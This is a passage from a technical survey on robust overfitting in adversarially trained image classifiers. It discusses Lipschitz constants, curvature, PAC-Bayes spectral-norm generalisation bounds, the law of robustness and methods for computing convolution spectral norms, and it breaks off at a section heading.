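The values for the hardest images are 12 to 39 times those for the easiest. The values rise with the per-pixel limit in every row, but not consistently with the Euclidean limit. The pattern for difficulty is clear, but it supports the theorem less strongly than it appears to, because the theorem bounds the constant from below and the table bounds it from above. The values could therefore differ even if the true constants were equal. They also don't account for the margins, which may rise with the constant.

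The upper bound also rose during training on all three sets of images, though much faster on the hardest. There was no robust overfitting on the easiest images, so a rising bound is not enough to produce it.

The theorem shows that fitting noisy labels leads to a large Lipschitz constant, but it does not show that the large constant causes poor robustness. In a 2025 conference presentation, Liu and colleagues argued that a large constant indicates vulnerability to attack, and that if the training loss is small, this vulnerability must appear as a generalisation gap. The second claim is sound, because a network with almost no robust training error can only make its errors on new images. The first is weaker, because a function with a large global constant can still be flat around every image.

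The theorem implies that a model whose Lipschitz constant stays below the bound cannot fit the perturbed training set as closely as the theorem assumes. A Lipschitz limit could therefore prevent the late fitting of noisy labels, much as early stopping does. The theorem does not show whether such a limit would also raise the best robust test accuracy.

A small constant offers no protection if the network fits the noise anyway. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, consider a function with Lipschitz constant $L$, a mean squared error of $R$ on the unaltered training examples, and perturbations of Euclidean length up to $\rho$. They prove that its robust test loss exceeds its robust training loss by at least

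$$\sigma^2 - \big(\sqrt{R} + L\rho\big)^2.$$

With $\sigma^2 = 0.2$, $R = 0.05$ and $L\rho = 0.1$, the gap is at least 0.095. Halving $L$ with $R$ fixed raises this lower bound to 0.125. The smoother function keeps its loss low all around the training examples, but its expected test loss can't fall below $\sigma^2$. With noisy labels, a Lipschitz limit can therefore produce a small gap only if it also keeps the training error close to the noise level.

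### Slope and curvature of the loss

Li and Spratling (2022), in *Understanding and combating robust overfitting via input loss landscape analysis and regularization*, looked at how the loss changes around each image instead of at a global constant. For a small perturbation $\delta$,

$$\ell(x+\delta) \approx \ell(x) + \nabla\ell(x)^\top\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta,$$

where $\nabla\ell(x)$ is the slope of the loss with respect to the pixel values and the matrix $H$ contains its second derivatives, or curvature. Lowering the loss under attack therefore combines ordinary training, the first term, with an implicit penalty on slope and curvature.

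Li and Spratling trace robust overfitting to the first term. In ordinary training, too, the extra loss caused by an attack grows faster on test images than on training images. They tested this by subtracting a multiple of the ordinary loss from the loss in single-step adversarial training. Larger multiples produced a smaller gap between robust training loss and robust test loss. Adding a penalty on the slope to ordinary training also narrowed the gap. However, both changes may also weaken the fit to the training images, which alone would narrow the gap.

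Their account also explains why the problem gets worse over time. As the loss surface becomes more curved, PGD finds less harmful perturbations, which weakens the implicit penalty and can let the surface become more curved still. Li and Spratling tested both parts of this loop. When they trained a robust network for one epoch on perturbations they had weakened, by shrinking them or reversing some of their signs, its curvature increased. They also found that attacks were generally less effective on networks with greater curvature. Because these experiments manipulate parts of the proposed mechanism, they are better evidence of causation than a correlation between norms and test accuracy would be.

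This explanation gives the clearest reason to expect a Lipschitz limit to help, since a small local Lipschitz constant keeps the slope small. But when Li and Spratling penalised the slope directly, the benefit was modest. On a ResNet-18 trained with ten-step PGD, robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 46.5% at the best checkpoint to 40.4% at the end of training without the penalty. With the penalty, it fell from 46.5% to 41.9%, even though the final slope on test images was about a third lower.

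Their own method did better, though its robust accuracy still fell from 48.7% to 45.1%. It penalises the largest differences between the scores for an image and those for its perturbed version. This penalty reflects all the change in the scores between the two images, including the effect of curvature, while a penalty on the slope at the original image does not. A cap on layer norms limits the slope everywhere but still allows curvature, because a slope kept between −1 and 1 can switch abruptly from one to the other.

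### Features shared between classes

Wei and colleagues propose that the network first learns features that several classes share and later abandons them. Wheels, for example, help distinguish cars and trucks from animals. But a wheel in a picture of a car also raises the score for "truck", which increases the loss when the labels are one-hot. Once the training loss is low, the network can reduce it further by relying on features unique to one class, even though the shared features would still help on new images.

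To measure this, Wei and colleagues calculated how much each feature in the network's last hidden layer contributes to the score of the correct class, averaged over the perturbed test images of that class. They compared these contributions between every pair of classes and added up the positive similarities. On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255, the total was 16.7 at epoch 10, 25.6 at the most robust checkpoint and 9.0 at the last. The total hardly differed between the most robust and last checkpoints when the limit was 2/255, where robust overfitting is slight, or when the network learned from another network's softer predictions instead of from one-hot labels alone.

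In these measurements, reliance on shared features falls together with robust accuracy. No experiment restored the shared features without changing anything else (softer labels, for instance, also discourage memorisation), so the decline could be a symptom of overfitting rather than its cause.

Wei and colleagues support the causal claim with a simplified model of three classes. Each class has one feature of its own, and each pair of classes shares another. A linear classifier gives a weight $w_1$ to the unique features and $w_2$ to the shared ones. Above a certain perturbation limit, adversarial training sets $w_2$ to zero, although any increase in $w_2$ up to $w_1$ would make correct classification under attack more likely. Label smoothing raises this limit. The classifier fails because minimising the loss doesn't maximise robust accuracy. However, the loss is averaged over the whole population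 rather than a finite training set, so the model can't explain how a network comes to do worse on test images than on training images.

Nothing in the model suggests that a Lipschitz limit would preserve shared features. The model's loss is proportional to the overall size of the weights, so a tighter limit shrinks $w_1$ and $w_2$ by the same factor and leaves a zero weight at zero.

Any claim that the network abandons useful features must also account for what happens to individual test images. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) follows images that the network classified correctly under attack at its best checkpoint but misclassified under attack at its last. The last checkpoint still classified the unaltered images correctly, so it had kept enough of the relevant features to recognise them, but smaller perturbations were now enough to change its predictions. Either a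 steeper function around these images or smaller margins with the same slope would have this effect.

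## Generalisation bounds that depend on the Lipschitz constant

An attacker can change a prediction more easily if the function is steep around the image or if the margin is small. Generalisation bounds depend on both steepness and margin. They limit how far a network's error on new images can exceed its error on training images, and the limit grows with the product of the layers' spectral norms divided by the margin. This dependence is the main theoretical argument for spectral normalisation during adversarial training.

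### What a margin bound guarantees

Choose a margin $\gamma > 0$. A training image counts as an error if some allowed perturbation brings its margin down to $\gamma$ or below, and $\hat R_\gamma$ is the share of training images that fail this test. On new images, only a margin of zero or below counts as an error, so their share $R_0$ is the usual robust error. With high probability over the random choice of $n$ training images,

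$$R_0 \;\le\; \hat R_\gamma + \frac{\text{complexity}}{\gamma\sqrt n}.$$

The complexity depends on the weights. The inequality holds for all settings of the weights at once, including the one that training selects.

Choosing $\gamma$ involves a trade-off. Suppose a network withstands attack on 99% of its training images but keeps a margin above 1 on only 80% of them. With $\gamma = 1$, its robust error on new images is at most 20% plus the complexity divided by $\sqrt n$. A $\gamma$ close to zero lowers the 20% to 1% but makes the complexity term very large.

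### From spectral norms to the gap

The proof compares the trained network with copies that have random noise in their weights. If the noise hardly changes the outputs, the weights don't need to be exact, which limits how much they can record about individual training images. PAC-Bayes theory turns this idea into a bound. Behnam Neyshabur, Srinadh Bhojanapalli and Nathan Srebro applied it to unaltered images in 2017. *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Xiao, Sun and Luo, 2023) extended their argument to attacked images.

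Before seeing any data, choose a prior distribution for the weights, here a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. After training, add normal noise with the same standard deviation to the trained weights $w$. The PAC-Bayes theorem then states that, with probability at least $1-q$,

$$\text{average error} \;\le\; \text{average training error} + 2\sqrt{\frac{2\big(\mathrm{KL}+\ln(2n/q)\big)}{n-1}},$$

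where both averages are over the noisy networks. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the distribution of the noisy trained weights lies from the prior. In this case it is $\|w\|^2/(2s^2)$, so more noise gives a tighter bound, provided the noise leaves the predictions intact.

The spectral norms determine how much noise a network can tolerate. Suppose the network has $k$ layers, the noise adds a matrix $U_i$ to layer $W_i$, and no image has a Euclidean length above $B$. The signal that reaches layer $i$ is at most $B$ times the product of the earlier layers' spectral norms. The later layers can then stretch the error made at layer $i$ by at most the product of their own norms. Summed over all layers, the margin changes by at most

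$$2e\,B\,\prod_{i=1}^k\|W_i\|_2\;\sum_{i=1}^k\frac{\|U_i\|_2}{\|W_i\|_2}.$$

The factor $e$, about 2.7, allows for errors compounding across layers, and the formula requires that no $U_i$ exceed $1/k$ of its layer's spectral norm. If the noise in a three-layer network is 1% of each layer's spectral norm, the sum is 0.03 whatever the norms are. The product is 8 if every layer has a spectral norm of 2, and 1 if every norm is 1. The same relative noise can therefore disturb the margins eight times as much in the network with the larger norms.

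The last step is to choose the largest $s$ that keeps the change in margin below $\gamma/2$ with probability at least $1/2$. If all layers have the same spectral norm $\beta$, this $s$ is proportional to $\gamma/(B\beta^{k-1})$. Substituting it into the divergence puts the product of the spectral norms in the numerator of the bound and the margin in the denominator.

### The bounds under attack

An attack complicates the proof because the worst perturbation for the noisy network differs from the worst one for the original. The two networks therefore have different inputs as well as different weights.

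*Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization*, by Farzan Farnia, Jesse Zhang and David Tse, solves this for the fast gradient attack, which moves an image by a distance $\epsilon$ in the direction of the loss gradient. When the gradient is very short, a slight change to the weights can reverse its direction. Farnia and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the gradient is never shorter than some constant $\kappa > 0$ at any point within $\epsilon$ of a possible image. For a network whose layers have $h$ units each, the resulting bound on $R_0-\hat R_\gamma$, with both errors measured under this attack, is of order

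$$\sqrt{\frac{(B+\epsilon)^2k^2h\ln(kh)\,\Phi_{\text{fgm}}}{\gamma^2n}},$$

leaving out a small term that depends on the probability $q$. The complexity is

$$\Phi_{\text{fgm}}=\Big\{\prod_{i=1}^k\|W_i\|_2\Big(1+\frac{\epsilon}{\kappa}\prod_{i=1}^k\|W_i\|_2\sum_{i=1}^k\prod_{j=1}^i\|W_j\|_2\Big)\Big\}^2\sum_{i=1}^k\frac{\|W_i\|_F^2}{\|W_i\|_2^2}.$$

The Frobenius norm $\|W_i\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the layer's squared weights. Rescaling a layer changes both of its norms by the same factor, so the final sum stays the same. The expression in round brackets is the extra adversarial factor, which contains an upper bound on how fast the loss gradient can change between inputs. The term $\epsilon/\kappa$ converts this change in the gradient into a change in the perturbation.

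The assumption about $\kappa$ is hard to justify. Farnia and colleagues plotted the gradient lengths for a spectrally normalised AlexNet on CIFAR-10 and found them consistent with it. But they measured the gradients at training images, whereas the theorem requires the length to be at least $\kappa$ for every network in the class and at every point near a possible image. Successful training also makes the assumption less plausible, because the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss approaches zero as a network becomes confident in the correct label. The bound grows to infinity as $\kappa$ approaches zero.

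Xiao, Sun and Luo avoid the assumption by comparing the lowest margins that the two networks can have within the allowed distance of an image. If two functions differ by at most $c$ everywhere in a region, their minimum values there also differ by at most $c$, even if the minima lie at different points. The proof therefore never has to track how the perturbation moves. The only change from the argument for unaltered images is that inputs can now have length $B+\epsilon$ instead of $B$:

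$$R_0-\hat R_\gamma\;\le\;\mathcal O\left(\sqrt{\frac{(B+\epsilon)^2k^2h\ln(kh)\,\Phi+\ln(kn/q)}{\gamma^2n}}\right),$$

$$\Phi=\prod_{i=1}^k\|W_i\|_2^2\;\sum_{i=1}^k\frac{\|W_i\|_F^2}{\|W_i\|_2^2}.$$

This bound has neither the adversarial factor nor $\kappa$. It covers every perturbation within the limit, not only those from a single attack. It also holds for ReLU networks, whereas the proof by Farnia and colleagues needs a smooth activation.

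### A worked comparison

If three layers each have a spectral norm of 2 and $\epsilon/\kappa=1$, the product of the norms is 8 and the sum of the running products is $2+4+8=14$. If spectral normalisation then reduces every norm to 1, the product is 1 and the sum is 3. The table gives the square root of each complexity term without the factors that both bounds share.

| Bound | All norms equal to 2 | All norms equal to 1 | Reduction |
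|---|---|---|---|
| Farnia and colleagues | $8\times(1+8\times14)=904$ | $1\times(1+1\times3)=4$ | 226-fold |
| Xiao, Sun and Luo | 8 | 1 | 8-fold |

Most of the apparent benefit in the bound by Farnia and colleagues comes from the adversarial factor. Xiao, Sun and Luo show that a proof can do without this factor, so it reflects the method of proof and is no evidence that attacks make large norms more harmful. (When they restate the older bound, they leave out the square on the adversarial factor, which would give 85 and 2 instead of 904 and 4.)

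The adversarial factor is even larger for attacks with several steps. In Farnia and colleagues' separate bound for the projected gradient attack, it contains a geometric series with one term per step. With the settings from their experiments, 15 steps of $2\epsilon/15$ each, the norm term in the example falls from more than $10^{22}$ to about 3. The strength of real attacks grows far more slowly than this factor as steps are added. The twenty-step attack by Mądry and colleagues lowered robust accuracy only about 10 points further than their single-step attack.

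Residual networks benefit less from smaller norms, even in the tighter bound. Xiao, Sun and Luo replace each spectral norm $\|W_i\|_2$ in their complexity term with $\|W_i\|_2+1$, because a residual block adds its input to its output. For three residual layers, reducing the norms from 2 to 1 then lowers the norm term by a factor of 4.5 instead of 8.

### How the bounds compare with real gaps

Xiao, Sun and Luo computed the bounds for VGG-19 networks on three datasets. The generalisation gap is given in percentage points and the bound as a fraction, so a bound above 1 is larger than any possible gap.

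| Dataset | Ordinary training: gap | Ordinary training: bound | Adversarial training: robust gap | Adversarial training: bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.13 | $1.33\times10^4$ | 9.67 | $3.23\times10^4$ |
| CIFAR-10 | 9.21 | $1.34\times10^9$ | 51.41 | $5.97\times10^{10}$ |
| CIFAR-100 | 23.61 | $3.41\times10^{11}$ | 78.82 | $1.66\times10^{13}$ |

All six bounds are far too large to guarantee anything. They shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of training images, so bringing the robust CIFAR-10 bound below 1 would take about $4\times10^{21}$ times as many images.

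A bound this loose could still be useful if it rose and fell with the actual gap. Within each training method, it ranks the datasets correctly by gap, but it fails badly in comparisons across methods. The adversarially trained MNIST network and the ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network have almost the same gap, 9.67 and 9.21 points, but the bound is about 40,000 times as large for the CIFAR-10 network. Switching from ordinary to adversarial training multiplies the MNIST bound by 2.4 and the gap by 8.6, whereas on CIFAR-100 it multiplies the bound by 49 and the gap by 3.3.

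Lowering an upper bound on the generalisation gap doesn't necessarily lower the gap itself. Farnia and colleagues found that spectral normalisation tightened their bounds for AlexNet by a factor of about $10^2$ after ordinary training and $10^5$ after adversarial training. But if a bound of $6\times10^{10}$ fell by a factor of $10^5$, it would still be 600,000, which is too large to rule out any gap. Experiments, including those that Farnia and colleagues ran, are therefore needed to determine whether spectral normalisation narrows the gap.

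The theory can also motivate remedies other than spectral normalisation. *S2O* (2026) starts from the same PAC-Bayes bounds but derives a method that works on second-order statistics of the weights, meaning how they vary together. *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile* (2025) raises a more general objection to using such quantities as explanations. Modest changes to a network's size, optimiser or stopping point usually have little effect on how well it generalises, so if they have a large effect on a proposed measure of generalisation, it is hard to tell whether the measure reflects a cause.

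Looseness is not the whole story, because a cap on the norms does restrict what networks can represent. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, studied the adversarial version of Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely the losses of a class of networks can follow random signs. They bounded it from above by an expression proportional to the product of the layers' Frobenius norms. They also proved that, for some activation function and dataset, the complexity is at least of order

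$$\frac{(B+\epsilon)\prod_{j=1}^kM_j}{\sqrt n},$$

where $M_j$ is the cap on the Frobenius norm of layer $j$. In the worst case, then, the product of the norms really does determine how much the class can overfit. A trained network may be far from the worst case.

Even with a cap on the Lipschitz constant, robust generalisation remains difficult in high dimensions. In *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2018), Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett considered networks with a bounded product of spectral norms. For unaltered inputs, the Rademacher complexity grows at most logarithmically with the input dimension $d$. Under attack, it has a lower bound that grows with $\sqrt d$, the same growth that Schmidt and colleagues found in the number of examples needed for robust learning.

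### The ratio of norms to margin

Rescaling the weights can't tighten the bound because it changes the norms and the margins together. In the worked example, halving every weight lowers the norm term from 8 to 1, but in a network without biases it also cuts every margin to an eighth, so the ratio of the norm term to the margin is still $1/(\gamma/8) = 8/\gamma$. Capping the norms can tighten the bound only if training under the cap keeps the margins from shrinking in proportion to the norm term.

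Training can do this to some extent. The improvements of $10^2$ and $10^5$ that Farnia and colleagues measured already account for the change in margins. However, the figure for adversarial training relies on their own complexity term, whose adversarial factor exaggerates the benefit of smaller norms.

In Section 5 of their paper, Xiao, Sun and Luo ask why the robust gap is so much larger than the ordinary one. Their bound points to three possible causes: larger input norms, smaller margins under attack, and the spectral complexity $\Phi$, which depends on the trained weights. The input norms can explain very little, because with pixel values between 0 and 1 and a limit of 8/255, replacing $B$ with $B+\epsilon$ raises the bound by about 3%. On CIFAR-10 the bound is 45 times as large after adversarial training, so almost all of the increase must come from the ratio of weight norms to margin.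 Xiao, Sun and Luo report that adversarial training makes $\Phi$ significantly larger and conclude that $\Phi$, adjusted for the margin, probably contributes to the robust gap.

Xiao, Fan and colleagues measured a similar ratio in 88 VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They divided the product of the layers' Frobenius norms by the margin that 95% of the training images exceed. The ratio was consistently higher after adversarial training than after ordinary training. Part of this difference arises because they measured the margins of adversarially trained networks on perturbed images and those of ordinary networks on unaltered ones. An attack lowers the margin, which raises the ratio even if the weights stay the same.

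They also compared a VGG-19's errors on unaltered and attacked CIFAR-10 images. All figures are percentages, and the gap is the test error minus the training error.

| Training | Images | Training error | Test error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Unaltered | 0 | 10.45 | 10.45 |
| Ordinary | Attacked | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Adversarial | Unaltered | 0 | 26.34 | 26.34 |
| Adversarial | Attacked | 0.02 | 58.92 | 58.90 |

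An ordinarily trained network has no robust generalisation gap because it fails on every attacked image, including attacked versions of its training images. Xiao, Fan and colleagues attribute the rise from 10.45 to 26.34 points to the larger ratio of norms to margin, and they attribute the further rise to 58.90 points to the attack itself.

The evidence for this division is weak. Ordinary and adversarial training differ in much more than their weight norms, so the first rise could have other causes. For the second rise, Xiao, Fan and colleagues compare the constants in two bounds, one for unaltered images and one for attacked images. Apart from the perturbation limit, the constant for attacked images is larger mainly because it includes the network's width, a factor introduced by the method of proof. The table does show that weight norms alone can't explain the robust gap, because its last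 two rows describe the same network with the same norms, yet the gap more than doubles under attack.

Varying the weight decay comes closer to testing the remedy, since it changes the norms while keeping adversarial training in place. Stronger weight decay lowered the norms and improved generalisation, but it worsened the fit to the training images, and at $10^{-2}$ training failed completely. Robust accuracy was highest at $5\times10^{-4}$. Past that point, smaller norms could narrow the generalisation gap without making the network more robust on new images. Xiao, Fan and colleagues suggest that networks with small norms may be unable to fit adversarial examples at all, although they did not test this directly. Weight decay shrinks all the weights, so capping only each layer's largest singular value might worsen the fit less.

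Nor does a low ratio guarantee a small gap, as the networks that Dong, Xu and colleagues trained on random labels showed.

### The law of robustness

Every bound so far depends on the layers' norms, which usually overstate the true Lipschitz constant. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) instead asked how small the true constant can be once a model has fitted noisy data. Liu and colleagues later extended their theorem to adversarial training.

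Suppose a model with $p$ parameters trains on $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions, and let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the label for a given input. The theorem requires that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, so that smooth functions are nearly constant over most of them, and that the parameters are not extremely large. If the model's mean squared training error is at most $\sigma^2-\eta$, then with high probability its Lipschitz constant satisfies

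$$L\;\gtrsim\;\frac{\eta}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

up to constant and logarithmic factors. A model with about $n$ parameters can fit the data only with a constant of order $\sqrt d$. Fitting the data with a constant that doesn't grow with $d$ takes about $nd$ parameters.

The proof first shows that, under isoperimetry, a single function with Lipschitz constant $L$ matches $n$ random labels with probability at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ noticeably different functions, so the probability that at least one of them fits is at most about $e^{p-nd/L^2}$. This is tiny unless $L^2$ is at least of order $nd/p$.

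A larger network may be able to fit noisy labels under a Lipschitz limit that prevents a smaller one from doing so. Bubeck and Sellke note that early stopping could avoid the need for a large model, since their theorem applies only when the training error falls below the noise level.

It is unclear which side of this line a typical CIFAR-10 network falls on. If $d$ is the number of pixel values, $nd$ is about 154 million, or 14 times the 11 million weights of a ResNet-18. But photographs vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count suggests. Bubeck and Sellke cite an estimate of about 40 for the effective dimension of ImageNet, and the same value for CIFAR-10 would make $nd$ only 2 million.

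Bubeck and Sellke also applied their law of robustness to MNIST, in a calculation they describe as highly speculative. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, robust test accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% when a network reached roughly 200,000 parameters, and it was about 95% at 3 million. With an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law predicts a threshold between 1 and 10 million parameters. For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke estimated that good robust models would need at least 10 to 100 billion parameters, compared with 0.1 to 1 billion in the robust models of the time.

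These comparisons assume that a model with a small robust test error also has a small training error and a small Lipschitz constant. The converse is false, as one of Bubeck and Sellke's own constructions shows. They place a smooth bump at each training input. The bump's height equals the input's label, and it falls to zero at a distance of 1. When inputs are spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, almost all pairs are more than 1 apart. The sum of the bumps therefore fits every label with a modest Lipschitz constant, but it is zero at almost every new input.

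Later work relaxes the theorem's assumptions. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) removes the restriction on parameter size for two-layer ReLU networks, but its bound is weaker by a logarithmic factor. The restriction can't be dropped for deeper networks, since Bubeck and Sellke constructed three-layer networks with unbounded weights that violate the law. The original theorem also covers only models with a single output, whereas a classifier has one score per class. Peter (2026) extends it to several outputs in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*. With $K$ outputs, the lower bound on the Euclidean Lipschitz constant is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt K$, about 3.2 for ten classes, but this factor disappears if the label noise doesn't depend on the input.

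### Links to robust generalisation and stability

Bubeck and Sellke left open how their law relates to robust error on new data. More and colleagues approach the problem by considering all functions with Lipschitz constant $L$, whatever network computes them. For perturbations of any fixed size, they prove that the Rademacher complexity of the robust loss is at most of order

$$(1+LD)\,n^{-1/d}+\sqrt{\frac rn},$$

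where $D$ is the diameter of the input space and $r$ limits the mean squared robust loss of the functions considered. A smaller Lipschitz constant does tighten this bound, and the constant here is the true one.

Halving $n^{-1/d}$ requires $2^d$ times as many training examples. That factor is about a trillion for an effective dimension of 40, and far beyond any possible dataset for the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image. *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust* (Finlay, Calder and colleagues, 2018) proves that a model trained with a penalty on its Lipschitz constant generalises. The rate doesn't depend on the number of layers, but it too deteriorates rapidly as the dimension grows. In a synthetic example with 10% wrong labels, the penalised solution corrected the errors instead of fitting them. A Lipschitz limit can therefore filter out label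 noise when the examples are dense enough, but the proof gives little reason to expect good generalisation on images.

More and colleagues also derive lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant of a model that fits below the noise level. For the class of all Lipschitz functions, the constant must grow at least as fast as $n^{1/d}$, the rate that Wu, Huang and Zhang had established for arbitrary bounded data in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022). On CIFAR-10, $n^{1/d}$ is about 1.004, so this is hardly a constraint. For only those functions with a small robust loss, the lower bound depends on the perturbation size and weakens as the perturbation grows. It applies only if the model fits far enough below the noise level to outweigh a term proportional to $n^{-1/d}$, a factor close to 1 for images. Their results concern squared loss, and they ran no experiments.

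*The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) adapts the law to classifiers by replacing the Lipschitz constant with stability, the average distance from an input to the nearest point where the prediction changes. The average margin divided by the Lipschitz constant is a lower bound on stability, and rescaling the scores doesn't change this bound.

Under isoperimetry, von Berg and colleagues prove that a classifier whose training error is well below the best achievable population error can be highly stable only if it has about $nd$ parameters. Their version of the generalisation bound grows with

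$$\frac{L}{S^*}\sqrt{\frac{p}{nd}},$$

where $S^*$ is the average margin. As in the PAC-Bayes bounds, a smaller Lipschitz constant helps only if the margin doesn't shrink with it.

To test the theory, von Berg and colleagues trained fully connected networks of increasing width until each fitted at least 99% of its training images. In eight-layer networks on CIFAR-10, both the stability and the ratio of margin to Lipschitz constant rose with width, broadly tracking test accuracy. Standard weight norms did not track it. This agrees with an earlier comparison of more than forty complexity measures by Yiding Jiang and colleagues, in which many norm-based measures were negatively correlated with generalisation. Von Berg and colleagues changed the width of their networks rather than limiting the Lipschitz constant, so the result doesn't show that a limit would improve test accuracy. They also used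 ordinary rather than adversarial training, and test accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images was only about 50%.

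## How a layer's Lipschitz constant is computed and limited

Limiting a layer's Lipschitz constant during training means estimating its spectral norm after every weight update. For an $m\times m$ matrix, the exact calculation takes a number of operations proportional to $m^3$, which is too slow to repeat thousands of times, so training methods use approximations. If an approximation is too low, the layer can exceed its limit unnoticed.

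### Power iteration

Power iteration finds the direction that a matrix $W$ stretches most by applying the matrix over and over. It starts with a random vector $u$ of length 1 and repeats two steps:

$$v \leftarrow \frac{Wu}{\|Wu\|_2}, \qquad u \leftarrow \frac{W^\top v}{\|W^\top v\|_2}.$$

The estimate of the spectral norm is $v^\top Wu$. Before rescaling, each round multiplies the component of $u$ along each singular direction by the square of that direction's singular value, so the direction with the largest singular value soon dominates. For the matrix $\mathrm{diag}(10,1)$ and a starting vector with two equal coordinates, the first coordinate of $u$ is 100 times the second after one round, and the estimate is 9.95. After two rounds, the estimate is within 0.00001 of the true value, 10.

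Convergence is slower when the two largest singular values, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, are close together. Luo and colleagues give the error after $T$ rounds as proportional to $(\sigma_2/\sigma_1)^T$. With a ratio of 0.1 the error shrinks tenfold each round, but with 0.9 about a third of it remains after ten rounds. The estimate never exceeds the true norm, because $v^\top Wu$ cannot be larger than $\|W\|_2$ when $u$ and $v$ have length 1.

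A convolution slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across an image. For a layer with 64 input and 64 output channels on a 32 by 32 grid, the equivalent matrix has about 4.3 billion entries. Power iteration can avoid building this matrix because it uses only the matrix's products with vectors. In *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization*, Farnia and colleagues compute $Wu$ with the convolution and $W^\top v$ with the transposed convolution, which deep learning software already provides. Both operations use the layer's own stride (how far the kernel moves at each step) and padding (the border added to the image), so the estimate accounts for them.

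Weights change little from one update to the next, so Farnia and colleagues keep $u$ between updates and run only one round each time. They then rescale the layer:

$$W_{\text{SN}} = \frac{W}{\max(1,\ \sigma/\beta)},$$

where $\sigma$ is the estimated norm and $\beta$ the limit. With $\beta = 1.6$, a layer with norm 3.2 has its weights halved, while a layer with norm 1.2 stays as it is. Takeru Miyato and colleagues, who introduced spectral normalisation for image generators in 2018, set every layer's norm to exactly the target. Farnia and colleagues found that the looser rule trained classifiers faster.

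Normalisation adds little time compared with the attack. For AlexNet on CIFAR-10, it lengthened 40 epochs of ordinary training from 229 to 283 seconds, or by 24%. With a 15-step attack, the time rose from 2,917 to 3,077 seconds, or by 5%. But the timings are not fully reliable, because adversarial training of another network, Inception, with the 15-step attack took about 40% less time with normalisation than without it. Normalisation only adds work, so something else must have differed between those runs.

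### Why the kernel's own norm is wrong

Miyato and colleagues estimated a convolution's norm by arranging the kernel's weights as a matrix with one row per output channel and taking the spectral norm of that matrix. This measures how strongly the kernel responds to a single patch of the image, but doesn't account for each pixel belonging to several overlapping patches.

A 3 by 3 averaging filter illustrates the error. Its nine weights are all 1/9, so the rearranged kernel is a single row with norm $\sqrt{9/81} = 1/3$. If every pixel in an image is 1, the filter returns 1 everywhere except at the edges, where it averages in zeros from the padding. The output has almost the same norm as the input, so the operation's norm is close to 1. It is 0.994 on a 32 by 32 image and approaches 1 as the image grows.

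A pixel lies in at most $k^2$ patches of a $k$ by $k$ kernel with a stride of 1, so the convolution's true norm can be up to $k$ times the kernel's norm. Farnia and colleagues measured the error in an adversarially trained AlexNet with two convolutional layers and a target norm of 1.60. Their own method gave both layers a norm of 1.60. The shortcut gave the kernels norms of 1.60, but the convolutions had norms of 7.72 and 7.45. Together, these two layers could stretch a perturbation by a factor of up to 57.5 instead of 2.6, and the network overfitted more. An experiment that used the shortcut would therefore have tested a much weaker limit than its stated $\beta$.

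### LipBound: the norm from a kernel's frequencies

*On Lipschitz Regularization of Convolutional Layers using Toeplitz Matrix Theory* (Araujo, Negrevergne and colleagues, 2021) bounds a convolution's norm without iteration. The bound, LipBound, uses the pattern in the convolution's matrix. In one dimension, every row holds the same filter, shifted one place from the row above, so the entries are constant along each diagonal, which makes it a Toeplitz matrix. For a two-dimensional image, the matrix is doubly-block Toeplitz, meaning that its blocks repeat along the diagonals and each block is itself a Toeplitz matrix.

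The nine weights $k_{h_1,h_2}$ of a 3 by 3 kernel determine the whole matrix. They also define a trigonometric polynomial:

$$f(\omega_1,\omega_2)=\sum_{h_1=-1}^{1}\sum_{h_2=-1}^{1}k_{h_1,h_2}\,e^{\mathrm i(h_1\omega_1+h_2\omega_2)}.$$

The value $|f(\omega_1,\omega_2)|$ is the factor by which the filter amplifies a wave with vertical frequency $\omega_1$ and horizontal frequency $\omega_2$. For one input and one output channel, Araujo and colleagues prove that the convolution's norm is at most the largest value of $|f|$ over all frequencies.

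For the averaging filter, the sum simplifies to

$$f(\omega_1,\omega_2)=\frac{(1+2\cos\omega_1)(1+2\cos\omega_2)}{9}.$$

At zero frequency, where the image is constant, this equals 1. At $(\pi,\pi)$, where the image is a checkerboard of +1 and −1, it equals 1/9. The maximum is 1, so LipBound gives 1, which the true norm approaches on large images. On small images the bound is slightly too high. For example, the filter's true norm is 0.92 on an 8 by 8 grid, a size deeper layers often have. For a kernel with six channels, Araujo and colleagues found that the bound exceeded the true norm by 0.012 at an input size of 50 and by less than 0.0004 at 224.

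LipBound does not account for stride, but the bound is still valid because dropping outputs can't raise the norm. A stride of 2 keeps a quarter of the outputs and lowers the averaging filter's norm to about 0.56, while the bound stays at 1.

With several channels, the bound becomes

$$\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{c_{\text{out}}}\ \max_{\omega_1,\omega_2}\ \sum_{j=1}^{c_{\text{in}}}|f_{ij}(\omega_1,\omega_2)|^2},$$

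where $f_{ij}$ belongs to the filter from input channel $j$ to output channel $i$. This formula can be loose, because it adds up the output channels as if one input could drive them all to their maximum at once. Suppose a layer has 64 channels and averages each one separately. Its true norm is still about 1, but the bound is $\sqrt{64}=8$.

### Searching the grid

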